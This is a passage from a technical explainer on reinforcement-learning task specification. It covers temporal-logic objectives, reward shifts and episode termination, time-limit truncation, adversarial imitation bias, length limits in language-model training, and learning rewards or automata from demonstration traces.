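With θ = 0.1, this is 1 when p = 1 and about 0.99 when p = 0.999, so the learner no longer needs perfect precision. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) proves that GLTL objectives are learnable in the standard sense that, with high probability, a learner can get as close as required to the best policy after a bounded amount of experience.

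Littman and colleagues illustrated GLTL on a 25-cell grid, where the task was to reach a red cell without touching blue and then go to a green one. Under the best policy, the agent went around a blue wall to reach red, then straight through the wall to green, because the ban on blue no longer applied. Keeping track of the task increased the number of states from 25 to 98.

The teacher still has to choose the expiry probability θ, which brings back some dependence on the environment. Suppose a five-move route to the goal hits a hazard 10% of the time, while a safe route takes 20 moves. With θ = 0.1, the short route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9⁵, about 0.53, and the safe one with probability 0.9²⁰, about 0.12. With θ = 0.001, the probabilities are about 0.90 and 0.98, so the safe route is better. θ works much like a discount factor, and a value that suits a small office may be too large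 for a big one.

### Someone has to detect the events

Machines and formulas both need a labelling function. The function is easy to write for a grid, where the robot's cell determines the event. For a physical robot, someone has to build a detector for "holding coffee", just as Fasel and colleagues' keepaway lesson needed a ready-made test for whether the ball was out of bounds. If the detector counts an empty cup as coffee, the robot can earn the full reward for delivering one.

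Even accurate labels can be too coarse to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, describe AutoSpec, a tool that repairs SPECTRL specifications when learning fails. It treats the task as a graph of smaller tasks, each of which means getting from one region to another while avoiding unsafe states. When a smaller task succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec studies sample runs and tries four repairs in order:

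1. Shrink the target region to the part the learner actually reaches, and add places where it failed to the unsafe region.
2. Add a waypoint halfway along the successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to places from which the learner succeeded.
4. Add a route through another region already in the specification.

In one test, the target region included a blocked room from which the learner couldn't escape. Excluding that room raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20% to 60%, but average running time also rose, from about 240 to 390 seconds.

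Ambadkar and colleagues proved that any run satisfying the repaired specification also satisfies the original. The repairs therefore can't make the task easier by allowing new kinds of success, but they aren't designed to detect errors in the original specification. AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. When the researchers combined it with a learner that spread its practice thinly over the whole graph, the learner never succeeded at several of the smaller tasks, so AutoSpec couldn't repair them.

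### From ordinary language to rewards for subtasks

A teacher may prefer to describe a task in English. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o turn such descriptions into code for two reward functions. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the current state and the previous subtask. The other scores how the learner carries out the subtask. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote a single "flat" reward based only on the state and the action.

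In a simulated rescue task, the instructions were to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and to avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In a simulated kitchen, the robot had to chop vegetables in a given order. The model wrote 24 candidate rewards of each kind for each environment, and the researchers kept those that ran without errors and let the learner complete the task. Of the rewards they kept, 76.92% of the two-part ones led to perfect scores for delivery order, compared with 12.50% of the flat ones. For chopping order, the figures were 92.86% and 10.00%. Each percentage is based on fewer than 24 policies, but ratings from people who watched videos of the kitchen robots gave similar results. They rated how well the robots followed the chopping order at 4.47 out of 5 with two-part rewards and 1.70 with flat ones.

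The flat reward failed for a different reason in each task. In the rescue task, its inputs didn't include the previous delivery, so no code the model wrote could have expressed the instruction. In the kitchen task, the inputs were sufficient, but the model had to work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion, and only one candidate got the order right. Named subtasks therefore made the reward easier to write as well as more expressive. Qian and colleagues didn't compare their method with reward machines, which can track more than the previous subtask.

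### Following a specification the learner hasn't seen

Training a new learner for every formula is slow, so researchers have tried to train one learner that can follow any formula in a given language. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) built *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for such learners with 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm environments. They tested five methods on formulas like those used in training and on more complex ones that the learners hadn't seen. The table shows how success rates changed from the familiar formulas to the new ones, averaged over five training runs with 100 attempts each.

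| Method | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% → 1% | 58% → 4% | 37% → 0% |
| GCRL-LTL | 76% → 66% | 85% → 63% | 90% → 82% |
| RAD-embeddings | 91% → 79% | 92% → 69% | 96% → 75% |
| DeepLTL | 83% → 70% | 84% → 71% | 98% → 95% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% → 94% | 98% → 96% | 100% → 100% |

LTL2Action, which did worst, gives the learner an encoding of everything left to do in the formula, so a new formula can look unlike anything from training. GenZ-LTL, developed by the same researchers as the benchmark, gives the learner only the current subgoal and what to avoid while reaching it. HRM completed fewer laps in the cheetah task because it concentrated on one step at a time, but here that approach means that even a long new formula consists of familiar pieces.

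Tasks with no end were harder to do safely. When learners on the letter grid had to keep revisiting several letters forever while avoiding others, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 56% of runs and DeepLTL in 37%. GenZ-LTL, the only one of the three that treats safety as a separate hard constraint, broke it in 3%. GenZ-LTL also did best when Guo and colleagues put several robots in the same space, but it succeeded in only 69% of tasks that required them to cooperate. In all of these tests, the learner received exact information about which events were true at every step, so the scores don't account for errors in detecting events.

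## What does ending an episode tell the learner?

In the coffee task, a robot that steps on a decoration gets a reward of 0, the same as for crossing an empty cell. The step is still a serious mistake because it ends the episode. If the robot had the coffee and was five moves from the office, it loses the rest of the episode, which was worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

The learner receives zero reward after an episode ends, so whether ending is good or bad depends on the rewards it would have collected by continuing. Ending acts as a punishment if those rewards were positive and as a relief if they were negative. A teacher can switch between the two by changing the reward for ordinary steps, without changing the termination condition.

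### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose a teacher adds the same number c to every reward. The return of an episode with n steps then changes by

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

If all episodes have the same length, or none ever ends, adding a constant to every reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Otherwise the change depends on episode length, so it can favour longer or shorter episodes. For the shift to leave the best policies unchanged, all possible trajectories from each state must have the same length, according to Knox's lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Typical tasks with a goal or a way to fail don't meet this condition.

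For example, suppose a robot is 20 steps from a goal worth 10 and one step from a pit that costs 5. It can also walk in circles forever. With γ = 0.99, the returns are:

| Added to every step | Walk to the goal | Step into the pit | Circle forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | −5 | 0 |
| +1 | 26.5 | −4 | 100 |
| −1 | −9.9 | −6 | −100 |

With no constant added to the reward, the robot does best by walking to the goal. With +1 added per step, it does best by never reaching the goal, and with −1 added per step, by jumping into the pit.

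Smaller constants are safer, but how small they must be depends on the task. In this example, any bonus above about 0.10 per step makes circling better than reaching the goal, regardless of distance. A penalty is safe up to about 0.77 per step when the goal is 20 steps away, but only up to about 0.14 when it is 100 steps away. A teacher who tuned the penalty with the robot starting near the goal could therefore send it into the pit when it starts farther away.

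If an episode ends only when the learner reaches the goal, a penalty of −1 per step works well, even with no separate reward for reaching it. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps, so the learner's task, as Knox points out, is to minimise the average time to the goal.

### The gridworld lesson and keepaway

The printed reward in Fasel and colleagues' gridworld lesson is the number of steps so far, so an episode of n steps earns

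$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

The learner earns 15 for a 5-step trip, 55 for a 10-step trip and 5,050 for a 100-step trip. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns about 52 for a 10-step trip and 1/(1 − 0.99)², or 10,000, for never reaching the star. A learner that maximized the reward as printed would therefore stay away from the star.

Fasel and colleagues probably meant the elapsed time as a penalty, but negating it doesn't quite specify "reach the star quickly" either. Suppose the learner can choose between a route that always takes 10 steps and one that is equally likely to take 5 or 14. The uncertain route is faster on average, at 9.5 steps. But without discounting, the certain route has a return of −55, while the uncertain one averages −15 and −105, which is −60. The penalty grows with each step, so the learner avoids the risk of a long trip.

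The better choice also depends on how much time has already passed. After t steps, the remaining total penalty is 10t + 55 for the certain route and 9.5t + 60 on average for the uncertain one, so the uncertain route is better when t is above 10. The learner observes only its two coordinates, so it can't tell how many steps have passed. A reward of −1 per step avoids both problems, because the certain route then returns −10 and the uncertain one −9.5 on average, regardless of t.

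Rewarding elapsed time is right for keepaway because an episode ends only when the keepers fail. Unlike the gridworld reward, the keepaway reward also counts each second only once. The teacher doesn't need to add a penalty for losing the ball, because a keeper that loses it already misses out on the reward for the rest of the game. Keepers that could pass in circles forever would have solved the task perfectly.

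### When people hand out the rewards

A teacher can also watch the learner and reward it as it acts, and then the average reward depends on people's habits. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, looked at 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave mostly reward even though their programs couldn't clear ten lines a game.

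Generous trainers can create what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, loops of behaviour that earn more reward than punishment each time round. A learner that gives enough weight to future rewards will repeat such a loop forever, because reaching the goal would end the rewards. Knox and Stone studied this in six experiments. In each, the learner used a model of the trainer to predict the reward for each action in each state, and tried to maximise the predicted return.

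For the car task, which they studied first, they took the reward models of 19 trainers and had learners maximise them with discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. All 19 learners did as badly as the test allowed at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. Yet all 19 collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they failed at the task because they were good at maximising predicted reward.

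These trainers had originally taught a learner that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have behaved differently with a more far-sighted one. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment, in which people recruited online trained a robot live, using one key for reward and another for punishment. The robot had to cross a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 moves. Success fell as the discount factor γ rose, and 35 of the 42 trainers (83.3%) created at least one positive circuit. At high discount factors, trainers whose robots reached the goal relied more on punishment. One trainer reported that only the punishment key seemed to work.

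The third experiment turned the maze into a continuing task. Reaching the goal now sent the robot back to the start, and the rewards it earned afterwards still counted. This removes the problem in theory, because adding a constant to every reward in an endless task doesn't change which policy is best. In practice, robots with γ = 0.99 now did about as well as those with lower discount factors.

The far-sighted robots had also learned more than the shortest path. Of the 19 that Knox and Stone counted as successfully trained at γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the goal from all ten cells off that path. When the path was blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way. Only one of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, and none did at lower values.

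These results relied on a maze small enough for the robot to recalculate the value of every cell many times a second. The fourth experiment used a planner that mostly updated cells near the robot, as learners in larger worlds must. In the continuing maze, the median time to first reach the goal rose from 70 steps to 250. Knox and Stone suspect that generous rewards made familiar cells look better than unexplored ones, whose estimated value was still 0. With this planner, the continuing task had no clear benefit.

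The fifth experiment returned to the car, again with a learner that updated values locally. The continuing version did better than the episodic one at every γ from 0.3 upwards, by about 153 steps per episode at γ = 0.99. But performance was still poor at any γ above 0.9.

The last experiment added a pit to the maze, closer to the start than the goal was. In the episodic version, a trainer who only punished would now teach the robot to jump into the pit, as in the −1 row of the table above. The full planner on the continuing task did best on every measure. In the episodic version, the full planner reached the goal a tenth as often as the local one, perhaps because a weaker planner is less likely to find a positive circuit.

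Knox and Stone recommend that learners either treat the task as continuing or value only near-term reward. For current applications they favour the second option, because most tasks are too large for the full planner that the first requires. A learner with γ = 0 ignores everything after the present step, so the end of an episode can't mislead it. But its trainer has to judge every move, and the learner finds out nothing about the goal.

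### When time runs out

A learner that mistakes truncation for termination will wrongly conclude that it could have earned nothing more. The mistake enters through bootstrapping, in which a learner updates its estimate of one state's value using its estimate for the next. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves its estimate for s towards a target:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma\, \hat v(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

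Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, never falls, and has a discount factor of 0.99. The value of being upright is always 100. Suppose the teacher then resets the robot every 200 steps. If the learner treats the reset as termination, the value of the same upright position is about 87 at the start of an episode and 1 on the last step. A learner that doesn't observe the time step can't distinguish these cases, so its estimate falls between the two values. If it instead bootstraps at the reset, adding the discounted value of the next state to the reward, the target on the last step is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

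*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) argues that how a learner should treat a time limit depends on whether the limit is part of the task. If it is, the learner needs to observe the time remaining. In the paper's simplest example, a learner can wait without penalty or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 at every further step. The best policy is to jump on the very last step, which the learner can't learn to do without observing the time remaining. If the limit is only there to organise training, the learner should bootstrap when time runs out.

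The comparison of the two treatments used a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20. Each move gave a reward of −1, staying put gave 0, and episodes lasted at most three steps.

- A learner that saw the clock went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed put, which is best when the limit is real.
- A learner that bootstrapped at the limit always headed for the goal worth 50, which is best when there is no real limit.
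- A standard learner did neither, and headed for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there in time. This was wrong for both tasks.

The choice matters just as much for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When it had 300 steps and could see how much time was left, it learned to throw itself forward at the end. That works if the episode stops there, but the robot falls if the run continues. When it bootstrapped instead, it learned from episodes of only 200 steps to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

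OpenAI's Gym, the software that Pardo and colleagues used, made this mistake easy because it reported a time limit as an ordinary termination by default. They had to remove that feature before they could bootstrap at time limits. Gym's successor, Gymnasium, avoids the problem by using separate flags, `terminated` and `truncated`. The program should reset the environment when either flag is set, but should use only `terminated` when computing the learner's target.

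Bootstrapping works only if the estimate at the cut-off is reliable. A learner that always starts in the same place and stops after 50 steps may never reach the states that come later. Pardo and colleagues therefore suggest varying the start states, so that some episodes begin where others were cut short.

### Learned rewards with a built-in sign

In adversarial imitation learning, the rewards come from a classifier, called the discriminator, that learns to tell an expert's recorded actions from the learner's. It gives each action a number D between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the action looks like the expert's. The learner's reward is often −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive.

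Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that the first formula can reward a learner for not finishing. In their example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for each move from 1 to 2, 0.48 for the move to the goal and nothing for the step back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06. For the direct route to earn more, the reward for moving from 1 to 2 would have to be less than about 2% of the reward for the final move.

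The sign of the reward can also make imitation look more successful than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the Hopper robot with a discriminator that had learned nothing and gave 0.5 for every action. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because a constant positive reward teaches it to stay upright. The same reward formula failed completely with a robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, even though the discriminator had 600 human demonstrations to learn from.

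*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this problem survival bias and the opposite problem termination bias. In termination bias, a learner that receives only negative rewards ends the episode as soon as it can.

Kostrikov and colleagues solve this by adding an absorbing state to the end of every recorded run and every practice run. The discriminator learns a reward for that state, so everything after the end is no longer assumed to be worth zero. If the reward is 0.3 per step, reaching the end is worth a further 0.99 × 0.3/0.01, or about 30, which is easily enough to outweigh a detour. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

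But their method represents every ending by the same absorbing state, so a dropped block and a delivered one look the same after the episode ends. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* warns that this can hinder learning when only some endings count as success.

### Answers that run out of room

When a language model answers a maths question, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the episode ends when the model marks its answer as complete. Developers also set a maximum length to limit the computation used in training. A model that reaches this limit usually hasn't stated a final answer, so the verifier has no answer to mark correct.

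*DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. By default, cut-off answers also got a penalty, so sound reasoning could count as a failure just because it was long. The model couldn't bootstrap as Pardo and colleagues recommend, because the training method doesn't estimate future rewards. It only compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same question.

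The developers instead left cut-off answers out of the update, which they call overlong filtering. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. Another change raised it to 38, and adding a gradual penalty for length then raised it to 41. The penalty is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 20,480, where the model has to stop. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore earns 0.5.

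The length penalty makes keeping answers short part of the task, while filtering treats the length limit as a truncation that shouldn't affect what the model learns.

Later studies found that filtering helps most when the limit is tight. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), with a limit of 8,000 tokens, about 30% of answers were too long at the start of training, and filtering clearly helped. With a limit of 32,000, the model did better without filtering, scoring 71.4 rather than 70.2 on AIME 2024 and 48.0 rather than 45.1 on a coding benchmark. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) also found a large benefit at 8,000 tokens but little at 20,000, where the filter mostly removed unproductive answers.

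One explanation is that, with filtering, training makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't penalise answers that never finish. On a question the model can't solve, it can therefore drift towards rambling until it reaches the limit. This resembles the robot that circles because every way of ending the episode is worse. In *VL Norm* (2025), filtering produced the longest answers of the methods compared, which the paper attributes to the missing penalty. A gradual penalty produced the shortest answers and limited exploration. Neither filtering nor the gradual penalty improved results in that setting.

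In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise for coding models, filtering only a random share of the cut-off answers and never those whose last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128. When they filtered every cut-off answer, performance rose quickly and then fell. With partial filtering, it was more stable and ended higher. Their full method scored 23.3% on a coding benchmark with a small model, compared with 20.4% for DAPO's method, but it also included other changes.

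Researchers also disagree about whether to start with a tight limit. Li and colleagues found that a tight initial limit left models with shorter and less varied answers even after they raised it. But *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that skipping the 8,000-token stage led to worse results, possibly because that stage taught the model to reason more compactly. The two projects used different models and tasks, so a developer would have to test this for each new model.

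A developer who wants short answers can make the length limit part of the reward. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives 1 for an answer that is correct and within a set length, and 0 otherwise. A limit can have a similar effect when nobody intends it. *PAEC* (2026) capped answers at 3,072 tokens to save computation. About a tenth of answers hit the cap early in training, and the model gradually learned to write answers that fit.

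## What does an example trace convey, and what does it leave open?

A trace is a recording of one particular run. On the four-by-four floor, take the run that goes north three times and then east three times. If we write each cell as (column, row), counting from the south-west corner, the robot visits

$$(1,1) \to (1,2) \to (1,3) \to (1,4) \to (2,4) \to (3,4) \to (4,4)$$

and stops at the dock. The open stairwell is at (4,1). This run fits at least four tasks, which call for different behaviour if the robot starts at (3,1), just west of the stairwell.

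| Task | What the robot should do from (3,1) |
|---|---|
| Reach the dock | Go north three times and east once, but not east first |
| Reach any safe cell in the east column | Go north, then east |
| Reach the dock without entering the four middle cells | Go back west along the south wall and then all the way round, eight moves in total |
| Follow the recorded route | Unknown, because the cell isn't on the route |

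The recording shows that this route is possible and, if the teacher approves of it, acceptable. It doesn't show why the robot went that way. Of the 20 shortest routes from the corner to the dock, 19 avoid the stairwell, and the recording doesn't show whether the other 18 would be just as good.

A learner can narrow down the possible tasks by making assumptions about the demonstrator. If the demonstrator was efficient, the task was probably not just to reach a safe cell in the east column, because the robot could have done that in four moves. Every method of learning from traces relies on some such assumption. The methods differ in whether they try to recover the actions, a reward function or a rule.

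### Copying the actions

Behaviour cloning is the most direct method, and it needs no reward or practice. It splits each trace into pairs of a state and the action taken there, and trains a model to predict the action from the state. The model then takes the actions it predicts.

The six pairs from our recording fit the policy "go north until you reach the wall, then go east". They also fit "go north if you are beside the west wall and can, and otherwise go east". But from (3,1), the first policy leads to the dock and the second leads straight down the stairwell.

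Even a good copy can drift into situations like this. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability ε in states like the recorded ones, and that after one mistake it is somewhere so unfamiliar that it never recovers. The expected number of steps it spends off course in a run of T steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon T^2 \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small}$$

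With an error rate ε of 1% on the recorded states, a copy that never recovers from its first mistake will take, on average, about half a wrong step in a run of 10 steps and 37 in a run of 100. A copy that always recovered at once would average 0.1 and 1. The first case is pessimistic, since many tasks are more forgiving, but it shows why a low error rate on the recorded states doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A recording of a flawless run also contains no examples of how to recover from the learner's own mistakes, which a person steering it live could provide.

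Language models have the same problem. Supervised fine-tuning, a form of behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict each token of a recorded answer from the recorded tokens before it. In use, the model has to continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes. Training by reward avoids this mismatch because the model learns from answers it has written. But a verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, and a model that never succeeds has nothing to imitate, whereas a trace provides a target for every token.

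### Inferring a reward

A learner can use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that would explain the robot's recorded behaviour, rather than copying its moves. It can then use ordinary reinforcement learning with that reward to find a policy for every state, including those the recordings never reached.

Too many reward functions fit a given trace. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every policy has a return of 0, so every trace is optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another easy way to fit any behaviour, which is to assign a positive reward to each observed action and 0 to all others. As we saw earlier, this reward makes any chosen deterministic policy optimal, but it contains no information beyond the actions themselves.

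Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 which rewards are consistent with a given policy. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their result for a reward that is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of a cell. Let μ(s, a) be the discounted amount of each feature that the demonstrator can expect to encounter after taking action a in state s and then following its usual policy. The weights w are consistent with the demonstrator's choice of a if, for every alternative b,

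$$w \cdot \left[\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\right] \ge 0$$

Every recorded move therefore rules out some weights, and the learner keeps those that satisfy all the inequalities.

Brown and Niekum use a grid of six cells, in two rows of three, to show that some traces are more informative than others. The exit is at the top left, the cell beside it is grey and the rest are white. In one trace, the demonstrator takes a white route although an equally short route crosses the grey cell. The learner can infer that grey is no better than white, but the two could be equally bad. A trace that starts at the top right is much more informative. The direct route crosses the grey cell, but the demonstrator takes a detour through three white cells. Ignoring discounting, grey must then be at least three times as bad as white. This one trace determines the reward as precisely as the demonstrator's entire policy would.

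Ng and Russell's algorithm deals with the remaining ambiguity by picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This avoids the zero reward, but the teacher may have had a different reward in mind.

### What an imperfect demonstrator reveals

A perfect demonstrator always takes the best action, so its behaviour never shows how much worse the other actions are. Demonstrators who sometimes choose worse actions can reveal more. A common assumption is that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the learner knows exactly how the frequency of a mistake depends on its severity, it can infer the severity from the frequency.

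Cao and colleagues studied a demonstrator that maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions, with weight λ. They assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy π, the environment, γ and λ exactly. The rewards that fit are then precisely those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\right]$$

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. With 100 states and four actions, the learner is looking for 400 rewards. The policy gives it three independent probabilities per state, or 300 numbers, so 100 remain free.

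The part of the formula that can be chosen freely has the same form as potential-based shaping, with −v as the potential. A teacher can use such shaping to add hints without changing the best policy, and for the same reason an observer cannot distinguish the hints from the task.

Cao and colleagues show that a second set of observations can remove almost all of this ambiguity. A learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees behaviour for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. For example, if a demonstrator walks through a door, the learner can't tell whether the door is rewarding in itself or leads to something rewarding. If a much less patient demonstrator with the same tastes is just as keen to go through, the reward is probably at the door.

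### When the ambiguity matters

A learner doesn't always need the exact reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data of each kind, and how much is acceptable for each use of the learned reward. The ambiguity left by demonstrations is harmless if the aim is to act optimally in the same environment from the same start states, because behaviour that is optimal under any of the remaining possible rewards is also optimal under the true one.

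New start states can change this. Suppose every recording starts in the cell just west of the dock and consists of a single move east. If docking earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, a reward of 1.3 for falling down the stairwell also fits the recordings. The stairwell is four moves from that cell, so falling is worth 0.9³ × 1.3, or about 0.95, which is less than the 1 for docking. But a robot that starts beside the stairwell would get 1.3 by falling and about 0.73 by docking. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal demonstrator leaves the reward largely unconstrained in states it never visits, as long as leaving its usual route doesn't become worthwhile.

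Changes in the environment can be just as harmful. On a wet floor, suppose "north" moves the robot out of a certain cell with probability 0.9 and leaves it there with probability 0.1. The true reward is 0 in both cases. The learner might infer a reward of −1 for moving and 9 for staying, because these also average to 0:

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 9 = 0$$

No demonstration on this floor could reveal the mistake. On a wetter floor, where the robot moves only half the time, the average becomes 4, so one attempt to go north is worth four times as much as docking. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward can fit the original demonstrations perfectly and still take any average value in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ. A learner trained in a simulator could therefore go wrong in a real building that behaves only slightly differently. This particular problem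 disappears if the learner considers only rewards that depend on the state and action, not on the next state.

All of these results assume that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of a person is never exactly right. For example, most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. But someone might prefer 100 dollars today to 110 tomorrow, and also prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. No constant rate makes both choices strictly better, so an algorithm that assumes a constant rate can only explain the reversal by wrongly inferring that the person wants different things in the two cases.

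Researchers have tried to build in more realistic models of people, or to learn the model and the reward together. As Skalse and Abate recount, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that infers both from a single stream of behaviour and is biased towards simple explanations will always have some useless explanations available. One is that the person wanted exactly what they did, mistakes included. A wrong reward can still produce the right behaviour, so this kind of error matters much more if a robot uses the reward to decide what someone would want in a new situation than if the aim is only to imitate them.

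### Inferring a rule

When a task depends on history, such as fetching coffee before going to the office, a learner can look for an automaton that fits the traces. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, ISA, that does this while the learner practises. ISA's automata resemble reward machines but have one end state for success and another for failure.

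ISA first reduces each run to a trace of the events that occurred, such as "coffee, office". It also requires the run's outcome. A goal trace ends in success, a dead-end trace ends in failure, and an incomplete trace stops before either. The automaton must accept all goal traces, reject all dead-end traces, and neither accept nor reject incomplete ones.

In the coffee task, suppose the only trace so far is the goal trace "coffee, office". A very simple automaton that accepts any run reaching the office fits this trace. Then the robot goes straight to the office and the episode continues, which gives the incomplete trace "office". Reaching the office therefore isn't enough, but getting coffee might be. An incomplete trace containing only "coffee" rules that out too, and the simplest automaton left requires coffee and then the office. None of these traces includes decorations, so the automaton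 accounts for them only after the robot has stepped on one and produced a dead-end trace.

ISA guesses and corrects in this way throughout practice. The learner acts on its current automaton until a run contradicts it. A logic program then searches for the smallest automaton that fits every run that has contradicted an automaton so far. If the allowed automata include a correct one, the learner revises its automaton only a finite number of times.

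The table shows the average number of traces used to learn the final automaton in Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' office experiments. Each experiment used 50 randomly generated floor plans.

| Task | Goal | Dead-end | Incomplete | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 seconds |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 3.9 | 9.3 | 15.8 | 19 seconds |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | 1.6 | 15.2 | 38.1 | 163 seconds |

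ISA used roughly as many goal traces, or records of successful runs, as there were different ways to succeed. A, B, C and D can be visited in only one order, so one or two successful runs are usually enough for that task. But a successful run also contains irrelevant events, and the learner needs many unsuccessful runs to find out which events mattered. Most of the information ISA relied on came from those unsuccessful runs, so a teacher who recorded only successes would leave it out.

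Longer tasks made the search much harder. The hardest one, in a crafting game, had five subgoals and required an average of 1.2 goal traces and 115.6 incomplete ones. Nine of its 20 runs exceeded the two-hour limit on a single search. When the searches finished in time, the learners performed about as well as learners given a hand-built automaton.

Some mistakes remain however many traces the teacher provides. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show a floor plan in which the robot can't get to the office without passing the coffee machine. Every run that reaches the office therefore succeeds, so the smallest automaton leaves out the coffee. This automaton is correct on that floor but wrong on any floor where the robot can reach the office without passing the machine. CoinRun has the same problem, and varying the floor plan is again a remedy.

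### When the recording itself is wrong

ISA assumes that the list of events is accurate, although real sensors make mistakes. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, show how badly even a good sensor can do. Suppose a coffee detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, and only 2 of the 108 cells on a floor contain coffee. When the detector fires, the probability that the robot has really found coffee is

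$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108}}{0.99 \times \frac{2}{108} + 0.01 \times \frac{106}{108}} \approx 0.65$$

The other 35% are false alarms from the many cells without coffee.

Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps these probabilities and uses them to generate ten possible versions of each recording, giving more weight to versions that come up often. The search may then ignore some examples if explaining them would make the machine too complicated. Prob-IRM also creates extra examples from the machine it has already learned, because a skilled robot mostly repeats the same successful route and stops producing the failures that were so useful for ISA.

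The researchers tested both methods with a noisy sensor for the first event in each task. At the highest noise level, 20% of detections were wrong. Prob-IRM still learned to deliver coffee, with or without mail, about as well as a learner with a hand-built machine. It also usually visited A, B, C and D, though it failed on one set of floor plans at that noise level. ISA did well without noise but got much worse with it, and never learned the four-location task reliably.

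Task length was again the main limitation. With 20% of detections wrong, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three locations, began to struggle at four and did very badly at five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful run without any errors falls exponentially as the task gets longer.

The method can also become too confident because it treats each detection as new evidence, even if the robot hasn't moved. In one worked example, a robot stays beside the coffee machine for three readings, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%. Parac and colleagues found that this made little difference in their experiments. A more important assumption is that the learner always knows for certain whether a run succeeded, failed or was incomplete, even though its sensors may be unreliable. They suggest that a human supervisor could provide this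 information.

### How many traces are enough?

A robot that copies recorded moves and can't generalise needs a recorded move for every cell it might enter, which on our floor means 14 cells. If the teacher records a new run whenever the robot reaches a cell without a recording, it will need at most 14 runs, because each adds at least one new cell. A learner that infers a reward can need far fewer, since one well-chosen run may determine what to do in many other places.

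In 2012, Cakmak and Lopes proposed a way to choose such traces. As Brown and Niekum describe it, a program draws random reward weights, counts how many still fit the traces chosen so far, and adds the trace that rules out the most weights. It stops when few enough weights remain.

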